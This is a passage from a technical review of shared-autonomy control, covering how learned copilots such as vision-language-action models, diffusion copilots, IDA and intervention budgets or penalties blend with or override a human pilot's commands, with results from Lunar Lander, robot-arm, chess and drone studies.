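By 2026, designers could also start from a policy that someone else had trained. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a network trained on demonstrations of many robot tasks. It receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and outputs movements. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combine a person's joystick commands with the output of a VLA called π0.5, without further training for the shared control itself. The VLA controls the arm whenever the person gives no command. When the person does, one of three rules applies:

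- *Takeover* gives the person full control of the arm's movement.
- *Equal blending* averages the two actions.
- *Cosine blending* gives the VLA a share that depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two actions, $1/(1+e^{-6\cos\theta})$. Its share is 99.8% when they point the same way, 50% at right angles and 0.2% when they are opposed.

Fourteen people tried two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them tried two on a real arm.

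| | VLA alone | Person alone | Cosine | Equal blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8% | 44% | 75% | 44% | 66% |
| Success on the real arm | 8% | 35% | 67% | 64% | 77% |

People had to steer for less than half of the time under every rule. A policy that almost always fails alone can therefore still be useful, since it may handle most of a task and need help at only one point. Equal blending gave no benefit in simulation, probably because one task required people to push against the VLA for long stretches. The best rule on the real arm did no blending. The person decided when to take and release control, as in Reddy and colleagues' quadrotor study. Later work also builds automatic switching rules on top of diffusion copilots.

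Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. It shortened his task times by 17% in simulation and 16% on the real arm, but he preferred direct control and reported a higher workload with assistance on the real arm. They warn that blending can fail when the VLA is confidently wrong. For example, if the VLA steers left around an obstacle while the person steers right, the blended movement may run into it.

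Partial diffusion transfers poorly to models such as π0.5, which generates 32 numbers for each movement. The version used in *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sends only eight of them to the robot. A joystick command supplies those eight but leaves the other 24 undefined, and filling them with random noise produced erratic motion. *Assistron* instead starts from pure noise and nudges every denoising step towards the person's command, which cut typical acceleration in a drawer task to about a quarter. In a longer tidying task, 17 people completed 91% of the subtasks with this system and 96% with a joystick alone. The system halved the time they spent actively steering, but they trusted it less.

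Another fix is to calculate the noise instead of drawing it at random. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, run the VLA's generating process backwards to find the noise that would produce a rough suggested action, then run it forwards again. Because each run uses only a limited number of steps, the result is similar to the suggestion but closer to what the VLA would normally do. Of 42 simulated tasks that the VLA almost never completed alone, this method raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on 11, compared with four for partial noising. Another AI model supplied the suggestions by choosing rough directions, so the result is more about the correction method than about shared control with a person.

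### What replaces the goal space

A diffusion copilot needs no list of goals, but the behaviour the pilot wants must appear in the demonstrations. Yoneda and colleagues assume that the pilot's intention has a non-zero probability under the distribution the copilot has learned. In the example with demonstrations at −1 and +1, if the pilot wants to go straight down and commands 0, an ideal denoiser sends the craft left half of the time and right the other half. The Bayesian copilot makes a similar error when the pilot flies to an unlisted site. A low $\rho$ lets more of an unfamiliar command through, but it also weakens every useful correction.

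Even behaviours with non-zero probability in the demonstrations are at a disadvantage if they are rare. If 90% of the demonstrations steer left and 10% right, the ideal denoiser without fresh noise reverses a command of +1 about 23% of the time at the lower noise level, up from 9%. The frequencies in the data act as an implicit prior over goals. Yoneda and colleagues avoided this bias in block pushing by recording equal amounts of data for both zones. Sun and colleagues describe a related dilemma about how varied the demonstrations should be. Uniform expert recordings allow precise corrections, but the copilot may then reject safe but unusual movements. More varied recordings make it harder to tell skill from harmless wandering.

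Large pretrained policies cover many more behaviours, but the assumption remains. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method expects people's corrections to stay within the VLA's own range of actions, and suggest returning full control to the person when corrections fall outside it. Fu and colleagues tested SAPS on tasks for which its VLA had received no extra training. Participants succeeded about 67% of the time, even though they told the system their goal aloud, and some complained that it "often resisted their inputs". Eight of the 12 ranked it as their least preferred method. Takeover avoids this conflict by letting the person do anything the arm can do, but the person must then do the part that is unfamiliar to the policy without help.

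Someone also has to obtain the demonstrations or the pretrained policy. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha and colleagues object that once a competent autonomous policy exists, remote control is often no longer the bottleneck. Their own residual copilot, which needs no such policy, did better than guided-diffusion copilots in most of their simulated comparisons. The objection is strongest for tasks like threading a nut, where the goal is obvious and the skill is hard to acquire. It is weaker when the machine can already do several things well and only the person knows which one to do, as with the disk and the two posts.

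## Deciding when the copilot should act at all

The diffusion copilots process every command, including good ones, which can make a skilled pilot perform worse. Suppose a copilot repairs 90% of bad commands but spoils 10% of good ones. Over 1,000 steps, it would repair 450 commands and spoil 50 for a pilot who gets half of them wrong. For a pilot who gets only 2% wrong, it would repair 18 and spoil 98.

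*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) measured such a loss in Lunar Lander. A simulated expert landed at the site in every attempt when flying alone, but in only 93% of attempts with a diffusion copilot that was always active. Constant help can do much more damage when the assistant is unreliable. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026), 12 people moved and stacked small objects with a robot arm. They succeeded in 83% of attempts alone, but in only 10% when the system averaged their commands with those of a vision-language-action model.

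An always-active copilot can still be useful if the pilots need a lot of help. In simulated tests, the residual copilot in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* consistently outperformed direct control. The pilots had a lot of room to improve, since even an expert working alone scored only 0.61 out of 1 on the hardest of the three tasks.

People may also want to keep control for its own sake. In a study with 24 participants, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found that more robot autonomy reduced people's sense that they were causing the arm's movements.

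### Budgets and penalties

Tan and colleagues limit how often the copilot intervenes, where an *intervention* is any step at which the executed action differs from the pilot's command. Their *budget method* allows a fixed number of interventions per attempt. The copilot observes how many remain, $b$, along with the state and the command:

$$s^b=[\,s,\;a^h,\;b\,]$$

Each intervention reduces $b$ by one. When $b$ reaches zero, the machine executes every command unchanged, and during training the copilot loses $\lambda$ points of reward if it tries to intervene. The copilot needs to observe $b$ because the same correction works when $b=1$ and does nothing when $b=0$. Observing $b$ also lets it learn to save interventions for a dangerous moment.

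The intervention budget holds in every attempt, even if training went badly, whereas the residual method's constraint holds only on average. But a copilot that has used up its budget cannot prevent a crash. Lunar Lander runs at 50 frames per second, so a budget of 50 interventions gives the copilot one second of control in total.

The *penalty method* has no fixed limit. It subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each intervention:

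$$\bar R=R-\lambda\,I,\qquad I=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a\ne a^h\\ 0 & \text{if } a=a^h\end{cases}$$

The copilot then learns to intervene only when doing so improves the expected return by more than $\lambda$, so the value of the worst action no longer matters. In the earlier value-threshold example, the best action had value 10 and the pilot's command had value 3. If those values already account for future penalties, the copilot intervenes at $\lambda=5$ and leaves the command alone at $\lambda=10$.

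The penalty method also has no similarity function, so it penalizes a small change as much as a large one. When the copilot in the example intervenes, it chooses "no steering, engine on" (value 10) over "left, engine on" (value 8), even though the second keeps the pilot's steering. With continuous commands, a designer must also decide how large a difference counts as an intervention, because a network's output almost never matches a joystick position exactly.

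Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect of $\lambda$ in a small grid world with a reward of 10 for reaching the target and a loss of 10 for entering water. When $\lambda$ was 3, the highest penalty, the copilot intervened only when the simulated person was about to enter the water. As the penalty fell, it also began to guide the person towards the target.

### Tuning the penalty automatically

A good value for $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards, which means little to a user. The *penalty-adapting method* asks instead for a target intervention rate $m$, such as 10% of steps, and adjusts $\lambda$ after each step:

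$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(I-m)$$

As in the residual method, $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ cannot fall below zero. With $m=0.1$, each intervention raises the penalty by $0.9\eta$ and each step without one lowers it by $0.1\eta$. These balance when the copilot intervenes in one step out of ten.

The copilots that Tan and colleagues trained tended to intervene often whatever the target. This result does not support their argument that a user who sets $m=0.1$ is in effect asking not to lose control more than 10% of the time. They acknowledge that the method cannot serve a user who wants very few interventions, and explain that the copilot still intervenes whenever the benefit exceeds the current penalty. But at a target of zero, the penalty can only rise, so in principle it should eventually exceed any benefit. It may have risen too slowly to do so within the million training steps.

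### Results in Lunar Lander and Super Mario

Tan and colleagues compared their methods with Reddy and colleagues' value-threshold copilot by the return each achieved at a given intervention rate. They used four simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and one in the first level of Super Mario Bros. For each setting, they trained ten copilots and tested each in 100 attempts.

| Method | Lunar Lander | Super Mario Bros. |
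|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Beat the value-threshold copilot in almost all comparisons | Near-optimal return while intervening in 21% of steps |
| Penalty-adapting | High returns, but frequent interventions even at low targets | About as good as the value-threshold copilot overall |
| Budget | Similar to the value-threshold copilot with three pilots; very poor with the lagging pilot | Not singled out |

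The lagging pilot takes many more steps per attempt, so the same budget covers a smaller share of the flight. A designer could scale the budget to the pilot's usual flight time, but would need to know that time in advance.

The copilots mostly intervened at sensible moments. With the thruster-only pilot, they intervened more often when the craft was tilted or falling fast. The penalty copilots rarely intervened above the landing pad, where this pilot does nothing. The value-threshold copilot intervened there unnecessarily, as expected from its relative threshold.

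Tan and colleagues treat the number of interventions as a proxy for the user's experience, but they ran no tests with human pilots. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* gives the idea some support. It suggests that the difference between the user's command and the executed one could be used to estimate part of a person's sense of agency in real time. That difference also reflects the size of a correction, which a count of interventions does not.

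### Fixing the interventions or fixing the return

Tan and colleagues maximize the return subject to a limit on interventions, while Schaff and Walter minimize corrections subject to a floor on the return. The two problems are mirror images:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\; C(\pi)\le c_{\max}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\pi}\; C(\pi)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J(\pi)\ge d$$

$J$ is the return and $C$ is the cost of intervening. Tan and colleagues count interventions, while Schaff and Walter measure the size of the corrections. Unlike Tan and colleagues' return, Schaff and Walter's contains no goal-dependent reward.

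If $J$ and $C$ were the same in both problems, matching limits would give the same solutions. In the earlier example, the light policy (average correction 0.1) earned 40 points and the firm policy (0.3) earned 120. If the average correction may not exceed 0.2, the best choice is to use each policy half of the time, which earns 80 points on average. If the designer instead requires an average of at least 80 points, the same mixture achieves this with the smallest average correction.

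An intervention limit and a return floor lead to different behavior when the pilot is better or worse than the designer expected. If the pilot is struggling, a limit leaves the pilot in control and crashes increase, while a floor makes the copilot take over as much as necessary to meet it. If the pilot is very good, a copilot trained to meet a floor may do nothing, even when a single correction would prevent a rare crash. One trained with a limit may intervene up to that limit for trivial improvements, because interventions below it aren't penalized.

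A user who mainly wants independence can express that more easily as an intervention rate, but a safety floor makes more sense if the machine could hurt someone.

### Intervening only when every goal agrees

McMahan and colleagues argue that a copilot should avoid only unnecessary interventions, and they reject the idea that interventions should be rare. Their method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), places no budget or penalty on interventions. A diffusion copilot proposes an alternative to each command, and IDA executes the alternative only if it is better than the command under every goal considered.

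To compare the two actions, McMahan and colleagues first train an expert by reinforcement learning with the goal visible. Its value function gives $Q_g(s,a)$, the return to expect if the machine takes action $a$ now and the expert then flies to goal $g$. For the pilot's command $a^h$ and the copilot's alternative $a^c$, the score is

$$A=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\operatorname{sign}\big(Q_g(s,a^c)-Q_g(s,a^h)\big)$$

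Each goal contributes $+1$ if the alternative is better and $-1$ if it is worse. The copilot intervenes only when $A=1$.

Suppose there are five landing sites. The pilot steers hard right, and the copilot proposes a gentler right turn.

| Goal | Value of the command | Value of the alternative | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 20 | 50 | +30 | +1 |
| Left | 30 | 55 | +25 | +1 |
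| Centre | 45 | 60 | +15 | +1 |
| Right | 60 | 65 | +5 | +1 |
| Far right | 70 | 68 | −2 | −1 |

The score is $(4-1)/5=0.6$, so the machine executes the hard right turn. If the craft then tilts so far that turning hard right is dangerous even when heading for the far-right site, the alternative is better for all five goals. The score becomes $5/5=1$ and the copilot intervenes.

One unusual goal can therefore stop the copilot from helping. The alternative is better by 14.6 points on average over the five goals, so a copilot that weighted the goals equally and maximized the average, as in Javdani and colleagues' formulation, would intervene. IDA ignores the size of the differences, so it doesn't intervene when the alternative is 2 points worse under one goal, even if it is up to 30 points better under the others. This avoids overriding a pilot who wants the far-right site, but leaves a pilot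 who is oversteering towards another site without help.

The same rule lets the copilot intervene for very small gains. If the alternative is better by 0.01 points under all five goals, the copilot replaces the command. With many goals, the rule is also sensitive to errors in the value function. McMahan and colleagues approximate a continuous goal space with 1,000 sampled goals, and a sign error for just one of them blocks an intervention.

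The paper describes the method as free of hyperparameters because it has no control-sharing setting to tune, but the diffusion copilot inside it still has a forward diffusion ratio, set to 0.2.

### Results with simulated pilots

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. The penalty copilot in the table uses Tan and colleagues' method. The plain-network versions are useful to compare with the penalty copilot because it has no diffusion model either. Each cell gives the success rate, with the crash rate in brackets.

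| Control | Expert pilot | Noisy pilot | Lagging pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 100% (0%) | 21% (76%) | 61% (39%) |
| Always-active plain network | 92% (0%) | 54% (1.6%) | 85% (0.7%) |
| Always-active diffusion | 93% (0.3%) | 75% (3%) | 92% (0.7%) |
| Penalty, plain network | 100% (0%) | 58% (4%) | 76% (8%) |
| Selective, plain network | 99% (0%) | 83% (0.7%) | 96% (0%) |
| Selective, diffusion (IDA) | 100% (0%) | 83% (3.3%) | 100% (0%) |

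Adding the intervention rule to the plain network raised success from 54% to 83% with the noisy pilot and from 85% to 96% with the lagging pilot, so the rule accounts for much of the improvement. The comparison with the penalty method is less conclusive because that method's performance depends on the chosen penalty and the figures do not show how often each copilot intervened.

In a second task, Reacher, the pilot moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target that can appear anywhere within reach. The simulated expert hit 18.8 targets per minute alone and none with the always-active copilot. McMahan and colleagues tested that copilot with three pilots and three arrangements of targets, and the hit rate was zero in eight of the nine combinations. They suggest that the copilot could not infer the target's exact position from the pilot's commands. Lunar Lander requires less precision, since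 any landing between the flags counts. With IDA, the expert still hit 18.8 targets per minute, and the noisy pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3.

### Eight novices

Eight people who had never played Lunar Lander then each made 90 attempts alone, 90 with the always-active diffusion copilot and 90 with IDA, without being told which was which.

| | Alone | Always-active copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
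| Landed at the site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or left the screen | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

IDA's success rate was significantly higher than either alternative's ($p<0.01$). IDA allowed more crashes than the always-active copilot but almost eliminated timeouts and landings in the wrong place. If a crash is much worse than landing in the wrong place, the always-active copilot might still be preferable.

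Participants found IDA easier than the always-active copilot and felt more in control. They rated the influence of their inputs about as highly as when flying alone. IDA intervened most often at the start, when the game gives the craft a random push, and near touchdown.

All the participants were novices, so the study does not test whether selective help protects skilled people. The evidence that it does comes from the simulated expert.

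### The goal space returns

IDA's copilot does not see the goal during flight, but the expert trains with goals visible, and computing the score requires a set of goals to compare. IDA still assumes less than Bayesian goal inference, because it needs no human model and does not infer which goal the pilot has. Checking 1,000 goals took about 3 milliseconds per step.

McMahan and colleagues tested two ways to relax the goal assumption in Reacher. In one, they invented goals by treating the positions the arm might reach next as possible targets. In the other, the expert trained with targets at only five locations. The table shows hits per minute when real targets could appear anywhere.

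| Control | Expert pilot | Noisy pilot | Lagging pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 18.8 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| IDA with the real goal space | 18.8 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| IDA with invented goals | 18.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| IDA with an expert trained on five locations | 18.5 | 2.4 | 8.8 |

The noisy pilot kept most of the benefit when the goals were invented. The expert did slightly worse, but this may be due to chance. When all the targets lay on a line, IDA with the real goals appeared to raise the expert's rate from 17.7 to 20.0, which is hard to explain if the expert was already optimal.

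With invented goals, the designer doesn't need to know where the targets will be, but still has to know that a goal is a position. That is obvious for a reaching arm and much less so for someone tidying a kitchen. If the real goal is missing from the set, it can't prevent the copilot from acting. In the landing example, removing the far-right site would raise the score from 0.6 to 1, and the copilot would override a pilot who was correctly steering there.

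The veto also stops IDA from correcting a pilot who drifts towards the wrong site, because the pilot's commands are good for that site. Farhadi and colleagues report a weakness consistent with this in a 2026 study where a simulated arm had to put a cube in one of three similar bins. IDA succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 74% for a copilot like Reddy and colleagues' and 86% for their own method, which infers the goal from a list. They attribute IDA's result to the ambiguous goal. IDA did better in a cursor task with 12 people, raising success from 72% to 92.5%, while their own method reached 98%.

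### What the theorem covers

McMahan and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the pilot is near-optimal, IDA does at least as well as the pilot alone, and if the pilot's commands are nearly the worst possible, IDA does at least as well as the copilot. The first guarantee follows from the bound

$$J_{\text{IDA}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{pilot}}-q\,\Delta r\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 D$$

where $q$ is a weighted intervention rate, $\Delta r$ is the range of the reward per step, and $D$ measures how much the pilot's and copilot's policies differ. A near-optimal pilot triggers almost no interventions, so $q$ is close to zero and the subtracted term disappears.

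Most people are neither near-optimal nor near-worst, and for them the bound is usually too loose to help. With $\gamma=0.99$, the squared factor is 9,801. If $\Delta r=1$, $q=0.05$ and $D=0.5$, IDA could do 245 points worse than the pilot alone without violating the bound. But two policies can differ by at most $1/(1-0.99)=100$ points here, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible result.

A more basic problem with the guarantee for near-worst pilots is that its proof assumes the pilot's command is at least as good as the copilot's alternative under every goal whenever the copilot does not intervene. The five-site example contradicts this, because the copilot did not intervene even though its alternative was better under four goals. A pilot who wants the left site but always steers right may be giving nearly the worst commands for that goal, but IDA would let them through because they suit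 a site on the right. The proof works only if the commands are nearly the worst under all the goals considered, as when the craft is about to tip over.

The argument for near-optimal pilots is stronger. If a command is already the best one for the pilot's real goal, no alternative can be better under that goal, which is enough to block the intervention. This requires the real goal to be in the set and the value function to be accurate.

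### When the pilot plays on

For pilots between those extremes, the score also relies on the assumption, built into each $Q_g$, that an expert takes over after the current action. But the pilot carries on. A fast descent may have a high value because the expert would brake in time, even though the pilot would not.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied this problem in chess. They proved that if an assistant may override only one move, it should choose the move with the highest expected result when the person plays the rest of the game. To estimate that result, they trained a network on 256 million positions from human games to predict the next move and the game's result at a given skill level.

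In simulation, a single move chosen this way gave players rated 800 a win rate more than 2 percentage points higher than the move recommended by Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. The advantage was about 0.3 points for players rated 2400, who can follow up strong moves better. The result changed when the assistant intervened often, because it then made many of the later moves too. Stockfish's moves were better for players rated 2400 once the assistant overrode more than about 5% of moves, while the human-aware choice stayed better for players rated 800 up to about 50%.

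Twenty people then played 600 games from positions where the simulations predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points. The human-aware move gave significantly better results than Stockfish's for players rated below 2000, but no advantage among the strongest players. The positions were hand-picked for a large effect, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it matters. The problem may matter less in Lunar Lander, where the copilot can intervene again a fiftieth of a second later.

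Tan and colleagues' copilots avoid the problem because they learn values from flights in which the pilot actually stays at the controls. This requires access to the pilot, or a good imitation of the pilot, during training. McMahan and colleagues train one intervention rule for everyone, but it evaluates every command as if an expert were about to take over.

### Intervention rules based on other evidence

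An assistant can also take its own competence into account. Du, Bowman and Zhang's system estimates how confident it is about which of five instructions the person is carrying out, $p_g$, and how capable the robot is of doing it, $p_r$. For the second number, it samples four movements from the vision-language-action model and checks whether they are smooth and agree with each other. The robot's share of control is

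$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\,5(p_g p_r-0.4)-\delta\,]}}$$

where $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1 as the robot's command diverges from the person's. If $p_g=0.9$ but $p_r=0.2$, the robot gets a 25% share when the two commands agree. A rule that ignored capability would give it 92%.

Participants succeeded in 92% of attempts with the full rule, 83% without assistance, and 44% with the goal-only rule, which considered only the system's confidence about the goal. The full rule's lead over unassisted control was about four attempts out of 48, and practice may explain some of it because everyone did the unassisted trials first. But practice cannot explain why constant blending and the goal-only rule did so much worse than no assistance.

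*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead treats each transfer of control as part of an optimal control problem. Its method estimates from past interventions how likely the person is to override the machine. In a task of holding a quadrotor at a set altitude, selective switching gave a lower value of the cost function than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout.

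If the designer knows the dynamics and can describe the unsafe regions, the copilot needs neither a goal set nor an expert. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) compute in advance a set of states from which the machine can always stay safe. At each step, their controller makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the machine in that set. In a simulated maze, 66 participants using the controller had no collisions and finished faster than without it. They also felt that the robot followed their actions more accurately, even though the controller changed some of them.

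Participants who started with the controller were slower when they later steered alone, which Chaubey and colleagues interpret as possible reliance. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) addresses the related risk that assistance makes people lose skill or keeps them from acquiring it. The method estimates which situations a learner is ready to learn from and takes this into account when assisting. In Lunar Lander, simulated learners trained this way flew better unaided than those trained with other shared-autonomy methods or with no help, and they crashed less during training.

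## Choosing the simulated pilots that train the copilot

Schaff and Walter's copilot needed 100 million training steps, more than any person could fly, so most designers train with a surrogate pilot and bring in people afterwards. A surrogate can run without breaks, and a computer can run many copies at once. The simulator also has access to the surrogate's goal, so it can score every attempt without human feedback.

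The drawback of training with a surrogate pilot is that it reintroduces a human model. Unlike a Bayesian copilot, the trained copilot doesn't use a human model during flight, but it has learned what commands mean from the surrogate. If people use the controls differently, some of its corrections will be wrong for them. But training needs only the surrogate's commands, not their probabilities, so a surrogate can be any program, including one that replays recorded commands.

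Even designers who train a copilot without a pilot use simulated pilots to test it. Yoneda and colleagues, whose diffusion copilot learns only from demonstrations, use simulated pilots because they allow large evaluations that other researchers can reproduce.

### Experts with a handicap

The simplest simulated pilot is a program that flies well but has its commands corrupted in some way. Reddy and colleagues intended their lagging pilot to represent slow reactions and their noisy pilot to represent pressing the wrong key. Their thruster-only pilot signals the direction of the landing site and leaves the flying to the copilot. They suggest that some people may be willing to do no more than that.

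These handicaps are crude imitations of human error. The lagging pilot responds to the current state whenever it chooses a new action, while a slow person responds to what the screen showed a moment ago. The noisy pilot's errors tend to cancel out, but the Lunar Lander players who flew as though gravity were weaker than it was kept making the same kind of mistake.

Simulated pilots with the same name can also differ in how impaired they are. The noisy pilot acts at random 30% of the time in Reddy and colleagues' experiments, 50% in Schaff and Walter's, and 60% in Yoneda and colleagues' version of Lunar Reacher. The effect of lag depends on the control rate. A pilot that repeats its last command with probability 0.8 holds each choice for five steps on average, which is a tenth of a second in Lunar Lander but a third of a second on a robot arm that accepts 15 commands per second.

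### Training with one pilot and testing with another

Reddy and colleagues trained one copilot with each of these pilots and one with no pilot, then tested every combination in 100 attempts. The table gives the success rates.

| Copilot trained with | Tested with no pilot | Thruster-only | Lagging | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Thruster-only | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
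| Lagging | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Noisy | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The thruster-only pilot succeeded in 46% of attempts with its own copilot (6% in the paper's main comparison) and in none with the copilot trained for the lagging pilot. A plausible explanation is that a copilot can learn to leave the main engine off when the lagging pilot does, because the craft usually doesn't need it then. But the thruster-only pilot leaves the engine off even when the craft is falling fast.

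The choice of training pilot mattered much less for the lagging pilot. Its success rate ranged from 29% to 38%, and with 100 attempts per combination, a gap of seven points is about one standard error. Only the thruster-only results clearly support Reddy and colleagues' expectation that every copilot would work best with the pilot it trained with.

They correctly conclude that the copilot trained with the thruster-only pilot helps that pilot more than others. But it helped the lagging and noisy pilots about as much as the copilots trained with them did, so a designer who didn't know which of these three pilots to expect would do best to choose this copilot. Perhaps learning to interpret commands it can't follow literally also prepares a copilot for commands that are mostly right, but not the reverse.

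Schaff and Walter ran a similar comparison with their residual copilot and added pilots that imitate people. They recorded nine novices playing Lunar Lander and trained a small network on each person's data to predict that person's command in each situation, a technique called *behavioural cloning*. During copilot training, the program switched between these networks at random, about once every 1,000 steps. They wanted the simulated pilots to fly in varied, human-like ways and reach as many different situations as possible.

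They tested each combination in 1,000 attempts. The table gives success rates, with crash rates in brackets.

| Copilot trained with | Lagging pilot | Noisy pilot | Imitation pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 38.9% (56.7%) | 19.9% (79.4%) | 0.3% (99.6%) |
| Lagging pilot | 55.2% (39.7%) | 49.3% (49.5%) | 0.9% (98.8%) |
| Noisy pilot | 82.8% (7.3%) | 86.6% (3.6%) | 14.7% (48.1%) |
| Imitation pilot | 62.4% (29.3%) | 60.2% (16.1%) | 0.3% (1.5%) |

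The lagging pilot did much better with the copilot trained for the noisy pilot than with its own. Schaff and Walter suspect that the noisy pilot provides more varied training. But the noisy pilot also crashes more often when flying alone, so a copilot has more to correct before it reaches a given reward threshold. The results in the table don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Random errors were still no substitute for human-like ones in training. The imitation pilots stopped crashing only when they flew with the copilot trained with them. But that copilot did not help them land, and they landed more often with the copilot trained with the noisy pilot, so the better choice depends on how bad a crash is.

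Schaff and Walter also tried training with all three kinds of pilot. In early experiments, the lagging and noisy pilots improved slightly, but the imitation pilots crashed significantly more often, possibly because the reward threshold constrains only the average over all training pilots. A designer who mixes pilots should therefore track each kind separately, and could set a threshold for each.

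The imitation pilots flew far worse than the people they imitated. A small error takes a cloned pilot into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where its next command is likely to be worse. Even so, the copilot trained with them helped people land in about 90% of attempts. A surrogate can evidently be useful for training even when it is much less skilled than a person, perhaps because it gets into similar kinds of trouble. Schaff and Walter report that imitation pilots made the copilot much more robust than handicapped experts did. But their studies with people used only the copilot trained with imitation pilots, so the one trained with the noisy pilot might have helped people more.

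### A family of pilots with adjustable habits

Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, made the variety systematic. Their copilot helps a person land a drone on one of several platforms. It sees the platforms through two depth cameras but doesn't know which one the pilot wants. The drone flies at the average of the two velocity commands. The surrogate has four traits, and the program draws new values for all of them before each training landing:

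- *conformity*, how readily the pilot goes along with the copilot
- *proficiency*, how well the pilot corrects a misjudged distance
- *aggressiveness*, how abruptly the pilot moves the joystick
- *speed*, how fast the pilot wants to fly

Each simulated pilot starts with an inaccurate estimate $\hat g$ of the position of its platform $g$, and updates it at every step:

$$\hat g_{t+1}=\hat g_t+\kappa\,\frac{a^c_t-a^h_t}{K_1}+\phi\,\frac{g-\hat g_t}{K_2}$$

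Here $a^c$ and $a^h$ are the copilot's and pilot's commands, $\kappa$ is conformity, $\phi$ is proficiency, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are scaling constants. Suppose the two commands agree and the estimate is half a metre off. If $\phi/K_2=0.1$, the error shrinks by a tenth per step, to 17 centimetres after ten steps. If $\phi=0$, the error never shrinks, and the pilot flies to the wrong spot. The conformity term shifts the estimate in the direction the copilot is pushing. A pilot with low conformity also pushes back harder the longer the copilot disagrees.

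This surrogate can represent a lasting error in one direction, which the noisy pilot cannot. It also reacts to the copilot, as real people do.

The group's earlier surrogate had only two traits, conformity and proficiency, and pressed keys instead of moving a joystick. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023), a follow-up, reports that the group validated that version with 33 people in simulation. To measure what the expanded surrogate added, Backman and colleagues trained one copilot with each surrogate and tested both in 1,000 simulated landings. The four-trait copilot succeeded in 96.4% and the two-trait copilot in 81.6%. Most of the two-trait copilot's extra failures were landings slightly off the platform, which they attribute to training pilots that did not respond to the copilot's interventions. The comparison is biased towards the four-trait copilot because the test pilots came from the same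 family as its training pilots.

Backman and colleagues also tested their copilot with surrogates built from the earlier work of Reddy and colleagues and of Javdani and colleagues. Their copilot had the lowest landing error with all three kinds of pilot, averaging 8 centimetres, compared with 33 for Reddy and colleagues' copilot and 40 for Javdani and colleagues' method. Both of the other methods were adapted from ones designed for different tasks. Reddy and colleagues' value-threshold copilot failed to learn when the platforms changed between attempts, so Backman and colleagues trained it only on the test layout. Javdani and colleagues' method overshot because it ignored the drone's inertia, and when the drone drifted towards a wrong platform, the method gave that platform a higher probability of being the goal. It produced the most direct flights, but it needed the locations of all the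 platforms.

Surrogates also make training easier than people can, because their goals are available to the learning algorithm. Backman and colleagues use an algorithm with two parts, an *actor* that chooses commands and a *critic* that estimates how good they are. Only the actor flies the real drone, so they could give the critic the simulated pilot's goal during training. When the critic did not receive the goal, the copilot landed correctly and safely 55% of the time by the end of training. Copilots whose critic received the goal reached that rate in the first 22% of training.

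Twenty-eight people then flew a real drone from a spot 11 metres behind the central one of nine platforms, where depth was hard to judge. Each person attempted ten landings alone and ten with the copilot, which had trained only with simulated pilots. Successful landings rose from 144 of 280 (51.4%) to 275 of 280 (98.2%). With the copilot, previous flying experience no longer made a measurable difference.

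The participants' commands support the decision to vary the simulated pilots' speed and aggressiveness. When participants flew alone, their average commanded speed ranged from 0.09 to 0.44 metres per second, and their average acceleration varied almost as widely. The simulated pilots did not reproduce the complicated descents that people made alone, but people flew more smoothly with the copilot, and so more like the simulated pilots. This suggests judging simulated pilots against assisted flights, since those are the flights the copilot will encounter.

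However, each simulated pilot's traits stay fixed during a landing, and the next landing uses a different one. Real people changed as they came to trust the copilot. They flew faster, took less care in choosing where to descend, and some described themselves as reckless. Their average landing error rose from 8 centimetres in the earlier assisted landings to 11 in the last four, while unassisted landings improved with practice. Four of the five assisted failures also came in those last four assisted landings.

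*Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) produces variety in a simpler way, by adding random noise to demonstrated movements so that a network learns to recognize the same intention in different operators' movements. The system infers intent from a movement instead of learning corrections by trial and error, but it must also work for unfamiliar users. The noise is independent at each moment, so it can represent an unsteady hand but not a habit of reaching too far left.

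### Replaying a few minutes of real control

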